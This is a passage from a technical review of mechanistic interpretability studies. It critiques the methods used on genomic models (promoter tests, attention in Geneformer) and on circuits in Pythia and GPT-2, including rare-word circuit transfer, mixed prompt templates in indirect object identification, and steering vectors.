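The training data also limit what the failures show. HyenaDNA and the version of Nucleotide Transformer in the study were trained on the human genome, and human cells do not use −35 and −10 boxes. Cheng and Zhang describe GROVER as a bacterial model and take its failure as evidence that the wrong training data did not cause the failures. But according to the title of the paper they cite for it, GROVER learns from the human genome. Evo2-1B is the more relevant test because it was trained on bacterial DNA, and it scored 46 per cent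 against the scrambled promoters.

The study tests scores without patching components or examining model internals, so it bears on circuits only indirectly. Suppose a researcher patched activations from compensated promoters into broken ones and looked for the heads that raised the score. A head that responded to any AT-rich stretch would look like part of a compensation circuit. If the researcher patched between compensated and scrambled promoters instead, patching that head would restore little of the score.

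Nullsettes, an independent benchmark, also moves parts around instead of replacing them. *Evaluating DNA function understanding in genomic language models using evolutionarily implausible sequences* (2025) describes how it rearranges an artificial gene and its control elements so that the gene should stop working. *Predicting function of evolutionarily implausible DNA sequences* reports that, across 12 models, success at predicting the damage correlated strongly with a different simple property, the likelihood the model assigned to the original, working sequence.

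### Reading gene regulation from attention

*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) examined Geneformer and scGPT, transformers that learn from measurements of gene activity in millions of single cells rather than from DNA sequences. Each gene is a token. Geneformer receives a cell's genes ranked by activity, while scGPT receives them with their activity levels. Cells control their genes partly through transcription factors, proteins that raise or lower the activity of particular target genes.

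An attention head gives every pair of tokens a weight that determines how much information passes from one to the other. Biologists have taken a high weight between genes A and B as a sign that A regulates B. Kendiukhov tested this interpretation in 37 analyses with 153 statistical tests.

The main data came from an experiment that turned down genes one at a time in a human leukaemia cell line and recorded which other genes changed in activity. For each of 280 turned-down genes, Kendiukhov ranked the others by the strength of their attention link to it. Kendiukhov scored the rankings by AUROC, the probability that a gene that changed ranks above one that did not. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

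Attention links from Geneformer's layer 13 scored 0.704, almost the same as the plain correlation between two genes' activity, which scored 0.703. The attention score alone is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned regulation. Properties of single genes did much better. On 151 of the experiments, ranking genes by how much their activity varied from cell to cell scored 0.881. Average activity and the share of cells in which a gene went undetected also scored above 0.8.

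These baselines ignore which gene the experiment turned down and produce the same ranking every time, so they cannot contain information about what regulates what. They succeed because some genes are more likely than others to show a measurable change after any disturbance. An attention link can score well above chance for the same reason if it is stronger for variable or active genes.

Kendiukhov tested whether attention added anything to these properties by training a classifier on 559,720 pairs of a turned-down gene and a possible target. The classifier's AUROC was 0.895 with the three single-gene properties alone, and adding attention changed it by −0.0004. When each gene that changed was compared only with five unchanged genes of similar average activity, variability and detection, the AUROC of attention fell to 0.609, and attention again added nothing.

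In retinal cells, a second cell type, Geneformer's attention scored higher than correlation, 0.747 to 0.658. But single-gene properties alone scored 0.942, and adding attention raised this by only 0.0001. Attention beat correlation because it was a better proxy for those properties, so its higher score isn't evidence that Geneformer learned regulatory links that correlation misses.

Adjusting for variability could remove some of the signal that the study was looking for, because a gene controlled by many transcription factors may vary more. This would help explain why the baselines do so well, but it would not be evidence for the attention links, whose supposed advantage is that they identify *which* gene affects which. A more serious limitation, which Kendiukhov acknowledges, is that no known regulatory structure of this kind was available as a positive control to confirm that the tests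 would have detected it.

### Switching off the regulatory heads

Kendiukhov also tested whether Geneformer depends on the attention heads that best match known biology. He ranked the model's 324 heads by how well their attention recovered published links between transcription factors and their targets, as listed in the TRRUST database. Switching off the top 5, 10, 20 or 50 heads left the AUROC between 0.701 and 0.704, with no significant change. Switching off 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697, a small but significant drop. Kendiukhov concluded that the "regulatory" heads matter less than random ones.

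The published figures suggest a simpler explanation. The test appears to score the attention links in layer 13, since its starting value is the same 0.704. A transformer computes its layers in order, so nothing after the attention step in layer 13 can affect those links. Switching off all the heads in layer 14, the MLP block in layer 15, or the MLP blocks in layers 13 to 15 together changed the score by exactly zero, as it would however important those later components are. Switching off the MLP block in layer 8, which runs before the scored links, did lower the score.

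The same problem probably affects the top-ranked heads. Attention matched TRRUST best in layer 15, so many of these heads may come too late to influence the score, while a random draw from all 18 layers will include many early ones. The random result was also unstable, since switching off 20 random heads caused a significant drop but switching off 50 did not. The effect seems to depend on which heads are drawn.

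Kendiukhov's check on the interventions supports this reading. Disrupting the top-ranked heads changed Geneformer's final output 23 times as much as disrupting the same number of random heads. Kendiukhov takes this as proof that the intervention worked and that the model has backups. It could equally mean that these heads matter more to what the model computes, and that the attention links in layer 13 are the wrong place to look for the damage.

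A fair comparison would use random heads from the same layers as the regulatory heads and measure performance at the model's output. *Interpreting Attention Mechanisms in Genomic Transformer Models* compares heads within layers in scGPT and two DNA models, and reports the opposite result. Heads strongly associated with biological features were more important for the task than uninformative heads in the same layers. The finding that single-gene properties outperform attention does not depend on this dispute, because it does not involve switching off heads.

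### The structure that survived

Geneformer's attention contains biological structure. It predicted physical interactions between proteins best in the first layer, with an AUROC of 0.64, and generally less well in deeper layers. Its AUROC for the regulatory links in TRRUST rose unevenly with depth, reaching 0.75 in layer 15.

The evidence that the regulatory part reflects more than single-gene properties depends on the control. When Kendiukhov adjusted for co-expression, the tendency of two genes to be active in the same cells, 97 per cent of the association with TRRUST remained. So attention does not merely copy co-expression, despite the paper's title. Adjusting for each gene's own properties had a larger effect, reducing the match for attention in layer 13 from 0.66 to 0.54, a loss of about 76 per cent of the above-chance part. Kendiukhov names single-gene properties as the main confound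 in the supplement. This stricter adjustment covered layer 13 in the leukaemia cells, so it is unclear whether the peak in layer 15 would remain after it.

*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) later looked beyond attention. It used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as a few active units, or latents, out of many. It matched 29 to 59 per cent of the latents in Geneformer and scGPT to known biology, and found groups of latents that were active together. But perturbation specificity, its test for regulatory knowledge, was only 6.2 per cent. This makes it less likely that the models contain detailed regulatory knowledge that the attention analysis missed.

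Results for individual transcription factors were more hopeful, with 7 of 18 showing a link signal reliably above chance. But 10 of the 18 had only one known target in the data, so their AUROC depends only on how that gene ranked among about 2,000. Three more had only two targets. LEF1 scored 0.997 because its one target ranked near the top. A target ranked at random would score at least that high about three times in a thousand, but would exceed 0.9 one time in ten.

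Kendiukhov resampled the cells, which tests whether that rank is stable but not whether LEF1's other targets would rank as high. Master regulators, which control broad programmes of development, averaged 0.80, against 0.58 for the other factors, but this difference was significant only before correction for multiple tests. Among the five factors with at least three known targets, it was not significant even before correction.

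## Rare and common words in Pythia: different circuits, same computation

Matching the categories and collecting plenty of inputs would have fixed much of what went wrong in the DNA studies. Makou and colleagues did both when they compared how language models copy rare and common words, and the two circuits still differed. But a circuit extracted from one kind of word usually worked almost as well on the other. They call this phantom specialization, a difference in structure without a matching difference in function.

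### A list of words to copy

Each input in the study is a list of unrelated words. For example, a list might begin *lamp river stone paper cloud garden*, continue with ten other words, and end by repeating *lamp river stone paper cloud*. The correct next word is *garden*, because it followed the same five words earlier. The list has 21 tokens and 16 different words, and the ten in the middle stop the model from relying on nearby words. The rule is the same for any words, so a researcher can use rarer ones without changing the task.

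Transformers typically solve this with two kinds of attention head. A previous-token head records, at each word's position, which word came before it, so the position of *garden* records *cloud*. When *cloud* appears again, an induction head finds the position with that record and copies the word there, *garden*. The corrupted input replaces the final five words with random ones, so the induction head has nothing to match.

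Makou and colleagues used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Pythia's training text, about 300 billion tokens, is public, so they could count how often each word appeared in it. In the main comparison, which left out the very rarest words, the four larger models copied correctly at least 92.9 per cent of the time at every frequency. Pythia-70M was correct 30 per cent of the time on the rarest words included and 67 per cent on the most common, so its results need more caution.

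### Matching the words

The study used only words that Pythia represents as a single token of unaccented letters. Makou and colleagues divided them into five frequency bands, with frequencies in each band varying by a factor of about 3.5.

| Band | Occurrences per million tokens | Words in the band | Words after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 0.4–1.3 | 935 | 97, not matched for length |
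| Low | 1.3–4.5 | 14,768 | 703 |
| Medium | 4.5–15 | 6,917 | 703 |
| High | 15–54 | 2,884 | 703 |
| Very high | 54–186 | 821 | 703 |

To keep length and capitalisation from confounding the results, the researchers removed every word with a capital letter and then matched the bands on word length. For each length, they trimmed every band to the number of words in the band with the fewest. For example, if the bands had 200, 180, 150 and 120 five-letter words, they would keep 120 in each. This left 703 words per band in total.

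Makou and colleagues analysed the rarest band separately, without matching for length, because it had too few usable words. Nearly nine in ten of its words contained a capital, and the 97 that remained were mostly long. Matching would have limited every band to at most 97 words and excluded most of the short words in the other bands. Each word would then have appeared in about 250 of a band's 1,500 lists instead of about 34.

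For each of the other four bands, they generated 1,500 lists, 1,050 for extracting circuits and 225 for testing. They did this three times with fresh draws of words. A control condition mixed words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. Five models, five conditions and three draws gave 75 circuits.

For each circuit, the extraction software used only one batch of the 1,050 available lists. A batch contained 256 lists for the two smallest models and 64 for the largest. Batch size was the same for every band within a model, so it could not create a difference between rare and common words.

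### How ACDC prunes edges

The researchers extracted the circuits with ACDC, an automatic method that starts with the model's whole graph and removes edges one at a time, working back from the output. To test an edge, ACDC replaces the activation passing along it with the activation from the corrupted list. Edges it has already removed stay corrupted.

ACDC then measures how much further the output has moved from that of the full model. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. The method removes the edge for good if

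KL without the edge − KL with the edge < τ,

where τ is a threshold that the researcher sets. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit that reproduces the model less closely. Makou and colleagues chose one threshold for each model using the control condition, then applied it to every band, so they could not have tuned it to favour rare or common words.

This procedure can turn a tiny difference between inputs into a different circuit. In an invented example, edges A and B carry the same information, either one is enough, and τ is 0.0016. ACDC tests A first. On common words, removing A raises the divergence by 0.0015, so ACDC removes A and must then keep B. On rare words, removing A raises it by 0.0017, so ACDC keeps A and can then remove B. The two circuits have different edges, although the model uses A and B in the same way on both kinds of word.

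The extracted circuits captured the copying behaviour. Each outperformed 100 random sets with the same number of edges. When the researchers removed a circuit and kept the rest of the model, accuracy never exceeded 0.44 per cent.

### Circuits that look specialised

Two circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than two from different bands. The table gives the mean Jaccard index for each kind of pair.

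| Model | Same band | Different bands | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.032 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.032 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.016 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.013 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.019 |

The confidence interval for the gap excludes zero in every model, so frequency does affect which edges ACDC selects, but the effect is very small. In Pythia-1.4B, a circuit for rare words and a circuit for common words share about 37 per cent of their edges, compared with about 38 per cent for two circuits from the same frequency band. Almost all of the difference between the rare-word and common-word circuits therefore comes from repeating the extraction with fresh lists, an instability that Méloux and colleagues also found. A researcher who extracted only one circuit from each band could mistake this difference for strong evidence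 of two mechanisms.

In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words also tended to be bigger. In Pythia-1.4B, the low band's circuits kept 3.2 per cent of all edges and the very high band's kept 2.5 per cent. The differences in size were not significant after correction for multiple tests, so they do not establish that the models use more edges for rare words.

Overlap generally fell as the models grew, and Makou and colleagues suggest this is because larger models have more alternative routes to the same answer. But the largest models also had the fewest lists per circuit, which could make their circuits less stable. The number of lists cannot fully explain the differences between models, since Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M both used 256 lists and had very different overlaps.

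Pooling the models can create a correlation that exists in none of them. Across all 75 circuits, the share of edges common to every condition correlated at 0.96 with the fraction of the model that the circuit kept, but the average correlation within single models was 0.01.

### Running a circuit on another band's words

A transfer test can show whether the difference in edges matters. The researcher extracts a circuit from one category and runs it on test inputs from another while corrupting everything outside the circuit. If rare and common words needed different mechanisms, a circuit for common words should fail on rare ones.

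Makou and colleagues grouped the low and medium bands as rarer words and the high and very high bands as more common words. The published accuracies, in per cent, let us compare each group's own circuits with the other group's.

| Model | Rarer words, own circuits | Rarer words, other group's circuits | Commoner words, own circuits | Commoner words, other group's circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 29.6 | 29.3 | 48.3 | 43.1 |
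| Pythia-160M | 90.1 | 86.1 | 93.7 | 91.8 |
| Pythia-410M | 96.1 | 91.7 | 96.5 | 96.5 |
| Pythia-1B | 92.0 | 83.4 | 93.6 | 92.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 82.9 | 71.7 | 90.7 | 92.1 |

In every model except Pythia-70M, circuits extracted for rarer words worked about as well on more common words as the circuits extracted for those common words. Circuits for more common words transferred less well to rarer words, losing between 4 and 11 percentage points in the four larger models. The 11-point loss in Pythia-1.4B is the strongest sign in the study that processing rare words requires something extra.

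Makou and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to circuit size, since a larger circuit is more likely to contain the components needed for words in another band. The Pythia-70M results fit this explanation, because the circuits for rarer words were smaller and the larger loss was on more common words. A direct test would be to extract circuits of equal size from every band and check whether the asymmetry disappears.

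A second extraction method, EAP-IG, gives partial support. It ranks edges by estimated importance and lets the researcher choose how many to keep. Its circuits overlapped with those from ACDC by only 0.28 to 0.60. Across ten circuit sizes, a circuit's average advantage on its own band never exceeded 4.6 points, and in some cases the circuits did better on other bands.

The rarest band gave similar results, although it had only 97 words. In the four larger models, its circuits kept 93 to 98 per cent of the accuracy of the other bands' own circuits when tested on those bands' words. The other bands' circuits kept 85 to 95 per cent on average when tested on the rarest words, and the figure was again lowest in Pythia-1.4B. The rarest words were also longer, so the loss could be due to length, rarity or both.

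### The edges that most bands share

Makou and colleagues next counted how many of the five conditions' circuits contained each edge. The edges found in all five form the universal core. In Pythia-1.4B, this core scored 12.4 per cent, compared with 87.9 per cent for the full circuits, so the shared edges alone were not enough to do the task.

When the rule was relaxed to edges found in at least three conditions, however, these edges recovered at least 99 per cent of the full circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Edges found in only one or two conditions were therefore almost dispensable. Those found in a single condition scored about zero by themselves, and only 1 to 2 per cent of them appeared in all three draws. If they belonged to a mechanism for rare or common words, they should have reappeared with new word lists from the same frequency band.

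Requiring an edge to appear in "at least three conditions" falls slightly short of requiring a majority of independent bands, because the control draws its words in proportion to frequency and roughly seven in ten come from the very high band. An edge used only for common words could therefore meet the requirement by appearing in the high band, the very high band and the control. This seems not to have happened much, because the four bands and the control contributed edges at similar rates.

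As expected, previous-token heads are over-represented in the core, and in Pythia-1.4B the core includes all 25 heads with the induction pattern. The circuits for every band therefore contain the same two-step procedure for finding and copying a word.

Another test was meant to isolate the edges that only one condition selected, but the published figures indicate that it did not. Makou and colleagues describe adding these edges to the universal core and measuring the gain in accuracy. In Pythia-1.4B, accuracy rose by 75.6 points on the same band and 73.3 points on the others, so they calculated that 97 per cent of the benefit transferred. This transfer efficiency ranged from 81 to 97 per cent across the five models.

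The gain of 75.6 points, however, equals the difference between the core and the *full* circuit. The same match holds in all five models, and the gains on other bands also match the accuracy of full circuits there. The test seems to have added everything outside the core, which rebuilt the original circuits. Its results agree with the transfer test because they are the same test in another form. The evidence that single-condition edges matter little comes from leaving them out.

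### Swapping activations between rare and common words

Makou and colleagues tested the full model with interchange interventions, which do not rely on extracted circuits. They ran the model on a list from one band, replaced the residual stream at the final position with its value from a list in another band, and checked whether the model gave the second list's answer. In the four larger models, it did so at least 94 per cent of the time for every pair of bands. Success rates for swaps within a band and between bands differed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

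This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers reported the result at the layer where swapping worked best, which was the last layer in three of the five models, including Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. Nothing after the last layer mixes information between words, so replacing the final position's activation there replaces the whole answer. In those three models, the swap had to succeed whenever the model got the second list right, just as patching the basecaller's final layer had to give a score of 1.

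In Pythia-1B and Pythia-1.4B, the best layer had two more layers after it, so success was not automatic. Even there, the result shows only that later layers can use an answer in the same form for rare and common words, not that earlier layers computed the answer in the same way.

Makou and colleagues did find one difference in how the answer develops. When they converted the residual stream at each layer into a prediction, the prediction settled later for rare words than for common ones, by about seven of 24 layers in Pythia-1.4B. A study that patched only a few layers could therefore find different scores for rare and common words, even if both used the same circuit. The cause of the delay is unknown.

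### Keeping an edge or the whole component

The result of a transfer test also depends on which edges the test keeps. Makou and colleagues used edge-level evaluation, keeping only the edges that ACDC had selected and corrupting all the others. Many circuit studies instead use source-level evaluation, which keeps all of a component's outgoing edges if the circuit contains any of them.

If ACDC selects three of a head's 100 outgoing edges, edge-level evaluation keeps only those three, while source-level evaluation keeps all 100. The difference is large for Pythia-1.4B, whose circuits contained only 2.8 per cent of the model's edges but used 44 per cent of its heads.

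| Model | Universal core, edge level | Universal core, source level | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 29.5% | 51.3% | 22 points |
| Pythia-160M | 61.8% | 95.4% | 34 points |
| Pythia-410M | 51.4% | 98.9% | 48 points |
| Pythia-1B | 41.7% | 99.1% | 57 points |
| Pythia-1.4B | 12.4% | 97.4% | 85 points |

Under source-level evaluation, the incomplete core of Pythia-1.4B appears nearly perfect because most of its accuracy comes from connections outside the core. This evaluation could also hide real specialisation, because it treats two circuits with the same components but different edges as identical. A circuit for common words might then pass a transfer test on rare words by using edges that ACDC had rejected. The high transfer in this study is more convincing because the researchers used the stricter method.

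### Could the method have found two mechanisms?

To check that the method did not always find high transfer, Makou and colleagues built a positive control in which they knew that two conditions used different mechanisms. Each input consisted of a cue, six random tokens, and a query that repeated one of those tokens. Depending on the cue, the model had to either copy the token that followed the query's earlier occurrence or ignore the list and answer from a fixed table learned in training.

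They trained ten small four-layer transformers, and seven learned both rules. Before extracting circuits, they disabled all the attention heads in the last three layers and, separately, all the MLP blocks in those layers. In six of the seven models, disabling the heads damaged copying but not the table, and disabling the MLP blocks did the opposite. In one of the six, disabling the heads reduced copying accuracy from 100 per cent to zero, while the table still worked perfectly.

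ACDC and the transfer test then found the separation in all six models. Mean overlap was 0.789 between circuits for the same rule and 0.211 between circuits for different rules. Transfer was almost perfect within a rule, but a circuit for one rule averaged 57.7 per cent accuracy on the other, where guessing would score 50.

The positive control showed that the method can detect a complete division of labour in a small model, but partial specialisation in Pythia would be harder to detect. For each Pythia model, the researchers had 15 comparisons of a circuit with circuits from other conditions, all tested on the same lists. They estimated that this gave them 80 per cent power to detect an own-band advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points in accuracy. That estimate is somewhat optimistic because it treats the comparisons as independent, although they share circuits and come from only three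 draws.

All five models showed a detectable advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points. Frequency therefore does make a difference, but on average it is tiny compared with the near-total failure to transfer in the positive control.

Makou and colleagues argue that even this small advantage is an artefact of using activations from corrupted lists, because it vanished when they set the removed activations to zero. The evidence is weak, because zeroing reduced the three largest models to less than 1 per cent accuracy, where no advantage could appear. The advantage did vanish in Pythia-160M, which still worked to some extent after zeroing.

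They also replaced the activations with averages, and the advantage was no longer statistically significant. But the estimates were larger in the three largest models, at 4.8 to 6.9 points, so specialisation could still account for a few points.

### A second task: singular and plural

The researchers repeated the main comparison on subject–verb agreement. A typical prompt was "The curtains near the scaffold", after which the model should give "are" a higher probability than "is". The corrupted prompt changed "curtains" to "curtain". In this task, they varied the frequency of the nouns and kept the two possible answers the same.

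Matching was harder because each noun's singular and plural both had to be single tokens. The low, medium and high bands each had 117 matched pairs. The very high band had only 46, too few to match for length, and the rarest band had none.

Circuits again transferred well between the matched bands. They did 0.2 to 1.9 points better on their own band, a difference that was significant after correction only in Pythia-410M. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered almost all of the circuits' accuracy. Circuits from the same band overlapped about as much as circuits from different bands, so frequency had little effect even on which edges ACDC chose.

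The signs that rare words use extra circuit components did not recur. Circuits for rarer nouns were not consistently larger, and in four of the five models, circuits for more common nouns transferred better than those for rarer ones. The asymmetry in copying therefore looks like a property of that task's circuits rather than a general effect of rarity.

### Token positions, latents and ordinary text

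ACDC either kept or removed each edge for the whole list. Rare and common words might use the same edge at different positions, and a transferred circuit would still work because it kept the edge at every position. Makou and colleagues estimated where the shared edges mattered and found that the profiles were very similar between bands, though slightly less similar than within a band. They did not extract a separate circuit for each position, so they could not test whether those small differences affect performance.

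They also treated each head and MLP block as a unit. A shared block may contain neurons or latents that respond differently to rare words, and an edge leaving the block would carry the output of all of them. *No Clustering, No Routing* (2025) found neurons in the final MLP layer of GPT-2 XL and Pythia models that provide extra processing for rare tokens. These neurons were scattered through the layer and were reached through the same attention patterns as for other tokens. Components can therefore be connected by shared circuits and still have some specialisation inside them. It is unknown whether circuits made of latents would transfer as well.

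The matching also limits how widely the result applies. To isolate frequency, the researchers removed names and other capitalised words, words that take several tokens, and most long words. This cut the low-frequency band from 14,768 words to 703, with the same lengths as the common words. This is the right comparison for testing whether low frequency alone produces a separate circuit. But rare words in ordinary text are often the names, technical terms and word fragments that the matching excluded, and they may need different processing for reasons other than their frequency.

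Copying a word also requires little knowledge of it. A model can repeat *garden* without using anything it has learned about gardens, and it needs only the noun's number to choose between "is" and "are". Rarity may matter more when the answer depends on what a word means, because the model has had fewer examples from which to learn a rare word's meaning.

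## Mixed prompt templates in indirect object identification

Makou and colleagues extracted separate circuits from rare and common words. Many studies instead pool several kinds of prompt and report one average effect for each component. The indirect object identification circuit, one of the best-known circuits in a language model, comes from such a pool. If a component works differently on different kinds of prompt, its average effect may not describe its effect on any of them.

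### The task and the 2022 circuit

In indirect object identification, a model has to complete a sentence that stops just before a name: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". It should answer "Mary", the name that appears only once. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out how GPT-2 small does this. They wrote 15 templates, filled them with random names, places and objects, and used two name orders:

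- ABBA: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to Mary."
- BABA: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to Mary."

A stands for the indirect object (Mary) and B for the subject (John). The model gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject in 99.3 per cent of 100,000 prompts, and the logit difference averaged 3.56.

The circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes. Its main steps are:

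1. Duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" to the first, which marks the name as repeated.
2. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry this information to the end of the prompt, where it turns later heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output.

The other classes support these steps, work against them, or take over when a researcher disables the name movers. The circuit kept 87 per cent of the logit difference with the rest of the model's heads knocked out. Both that figure and the score for each head are averages over all the templates and both name orders.

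### An average that depends on the mix

If a component raises the logit difference by 1.0 on ABBA prompts and lowers it by 0.4 on BABA prompts, its average effect depends on how many prompts of each kind the researcher uses.

| ABBA prompts | BABA prompts | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | +0.72 |
| 50% | 50% | +0.30 |
| 20% | 80% | −0.12 |

With about 29 per cent ABBA prompts, the average is zero and the component looks irrelevant, although it matters in both orders.

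A significance test does not reveal the problem. With 400 prompts, half in each order, and a standard deviation of 0.2 within each order, the standard error of the average effect is about 0.036. The average of 0.30 is then about eight standard errors above zero, even though the component does harm on half the prompts. The variance of the scores is more informative, because the difference between the orders accounts for 0.49 of the total 0.53, or 92 per cent.

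If two categories contain different shares of ABBA prompts, the imbalance will create a false difference between them in the component's results, as word length did for rare and common words.

### A latent that worked in one name order

*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal forum note, describes the general problem. If an intervention has a positive effect on one dataset and none on another, its average effect on the two combined is still positive. A researcher who sees only that average may conclude that the intervention works on all the data.

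The note's author ran into this problem twice. In work with Jacob Drori, the author found a latent in an attention layer's output that seemed important for indirect object identification when they averaged over all prompts. Its activations showed that it was involved only in BABA prompts. If such a latent had an effect of 1.0 on BABA prompts and none on ABBA prompts, the average over an even mix would be 0.5, which is wrong for both.

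The author nevertheless guessed that the circuit of latents from this work was "not unduly influenced by spurious factors". The author expected that calculating how much variance name order explains would confirm this, but had not tested it rigorously. The guess makes sense only for the circuit as a whole, because name order should explain much of the variance for a latent that is active in only one order. The guess also does not cover the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues found.

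The note recommends reporting the variance of an effect alongside its mean. It also suggests measuring how much of the variance a factor explains, provided the researcher has a reason to suspect that factor in advance. Trying factors until one fits would be a form of p-hacking, and so would removing awkward examples until the variance looks small.

### Steering vectors that push some answers backwards

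The author's other case was steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) made these vectors from multiple-choice questions in 40 datasets, most of them about a trait or opinion. For each question, they subtracted the activations for the answer that did not show the behaviour from those for the answer that did, then averaged the differences to get the steering vector.

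They then added the vector at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a line to the logit difference between the two answers. A negative slope means that the vector pushes the model away from the behaviour. The slopes varied widely between questions, and in several datasets almost half were negative. An average over all the questions can therefore rise smoothly with the vector's strength while many answers move the wrong way.

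The layout of the questions explained some of the variance in slopes. The answer showing the behaviour could be option A or option B, and in some datasets it could be "Yes" or "No". These two factors explained a large part of the variance in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others. Tan and colleagues plot the share explained for each dataset but give no overall percentage.

They had balanced the options before making the vectors. Balancing stops a vector from just meaning "choose A", but the vector can still work better for one desired answer than the other. Similarly, an even mix of ABBA and BABA prompts gives the two templates equal weight in the average, but the effect can still differ between them.

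*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) links the problem to variation in the activation differences from individual questions. Across 36 datasets, steering tended to work better where these differences pointed in similar directions. In those datasets, a vector made from a few questions already resembled one made from 500. Where the directions vary more, the average may fit few of the questions used to compute it.

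### One circuit from two tasks

Circuit extraction can have the same problem. Common methods score every edge on every prompt, average the scores and keep the edges with the highest averages. An edge that scores 1.0 on half the prompts and zero on the rest averages 0.5, so it ranks above an edge that scores 0.1 on every prompt. The resulting circuit can combine edges that the model never uses together.

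In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Daking Rai, Mor Geva and Ziyu Yao tested this by mixing tasks for which the model uses different mechanisms. Besides indirect object identification, they used addition, completing a repeated sequence, and entity binding, in which the model must recall which object is in which box. Each circuit kept 5 per cent of the model's edges. A circuit scores 1 if it matches the full model and 0 if it performs only as well as a fully corrupted one, though scores can fall outside this range.

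These are the results for addition and entity binding in Llama-3.1-8B:

| Prompts used to extract the circuit | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each task's circuit was almost useless on the other task's prompts, yet the mixed data produced one circuit that did well on both. Its edges suggest that it is not a single mechanism, although a researcher who saw only its scores could easily take it for one. Of these edges, 28 per cent belonged to the circuits for both tasks, 15 per cent only to the addition circuit, 55 per cent only to the entity-binding circuit, and 2 per cent to neither.

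A cruder extraction method gave a different result on the same mixture. Its circuit scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding, so it missed most of what the model needed for that task.

Rai, Geva and Yao also varied one task's share of the prompts from 0 to 100 per cent, in steps of 10 percentage points. In GPT-2 small, they mixed indirect object identification with sequence completion. When indirect object identification made up 30 per cent of the prompts, the circuit extracted from the mixture scored 88 per cent as high on that task as a circuit extracted for it alone. At 40 per cent, it matched that circuit. An uneven mixture can therefore also hide two mechanisms. The experiment did not vary the ratio of ABBA to BABA prompts.

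### Grouping the prompts first

To fix this, they group the prompts before extracting any circuits. For each prompt, they find the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99 per cent of the total edge score. They compress each set into 20 numbers, use a standard clustering method to group prompts with similar numbers, and extract one circuit from each group. The clustering does not use the task labels.

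Every cluster contained prompts from only one task. In GPT-2 small, four clusters contained indirect object identification prompts and three contained sequence completion prompts. The indirect object identification clusters partly followed known variants of the task, such as prompts with three people or with labels like "Person X" instead of names. The sequence completion clusters mixed patterns of different lengths.

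Variants of a single task were harder to separate. Rai, Geva and Yao compared 136 pairs of variants that differed in one respect, such as wording or the number of names. They extracted a circuit from each variant and ran it on the other. Both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7.

Clustering worked best on those seven pairs, which are the strongest candidates for different mechanisms. All the indirect-object prompts and 87 to 99 per cent of the entity-binding prompts fell into clusters dominated by one variant, compared with 50 per cent for random groups. The resulting circuits were less clearly divided by variant. Different circuits clearly worked on different variants in four of the seven pairs, and less clearly in a fifth. Random groups also showed a boundary between variants in two pairs. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better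 than random grouping.

In these tests, the researchers also set the number of clusters to the number of variants, because choosing it automatically had produced too many clusters. Someone exploring a dataset with unknown variants would not know what number to set.

### Families of circuits for single prompts

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a circuit for each prompt instead of averaging over prompts. Starting from the output, they took each attention head that mattered and looked for the signals that made it attend to a particular token. A signal is what one earlier component writes along one direction in the residual stream. They removed the strongest signals until the head's attention fell below a threshold, then repeated the process for the heads that wrote those signals.

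Researchers traced circuits for prompts with both name orders and 15 wordings, then grouped the circuits by how many edges and directions they shared. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into an ABBA family and a BABA family, with no clear grouping by wording. In Pythia-160M, they formed smaller families that mostly followed the wording. The right way to group prompts therefore depends on the model, and a researcher who balances name order but not wording may miss the main grouping in a model like Pythia-160M.

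One name-mover head in GPT-2 small, head 9 of layer 9, belonged to the circuits for both the ABBA and BABA orders but received very different signals in each. In a BABA prompt about Jack and Kelly, four earlier heads marked "Kelly" with a signal that Franco and colleagues describe as "second item in a parallel pair", which the name mover could use to find the indirect object. In an ABBA prompt, the indirect object comes first, so that signal cannot identify it, and the head relied on more general signals about sentence structure.

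One language model wrote these descriptions and another judged them. Franco and colleagues call the interpretations suggestive rather than conclusive. In GPT-2 small, 63 per cent of the signals passed their statistical test for having an interpretable meaning.

### Two mechanisms or two sets of edges?

Circuits with different edges can still perform the same function, as with the phantom specialization in Pythia. The two families in GPT-2 small are groups of circuits with similar edges and directions. A transfer test can show whether the families are also different mechanisms, and Rai, Geva and Yao's published scores include such a test for name order.

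| Model | ABBA prompts, ABBA circuit | ABBA prompts, BABA circuit | BABA prompts, BABA circuit | BABA prompts, ABBA circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.85 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

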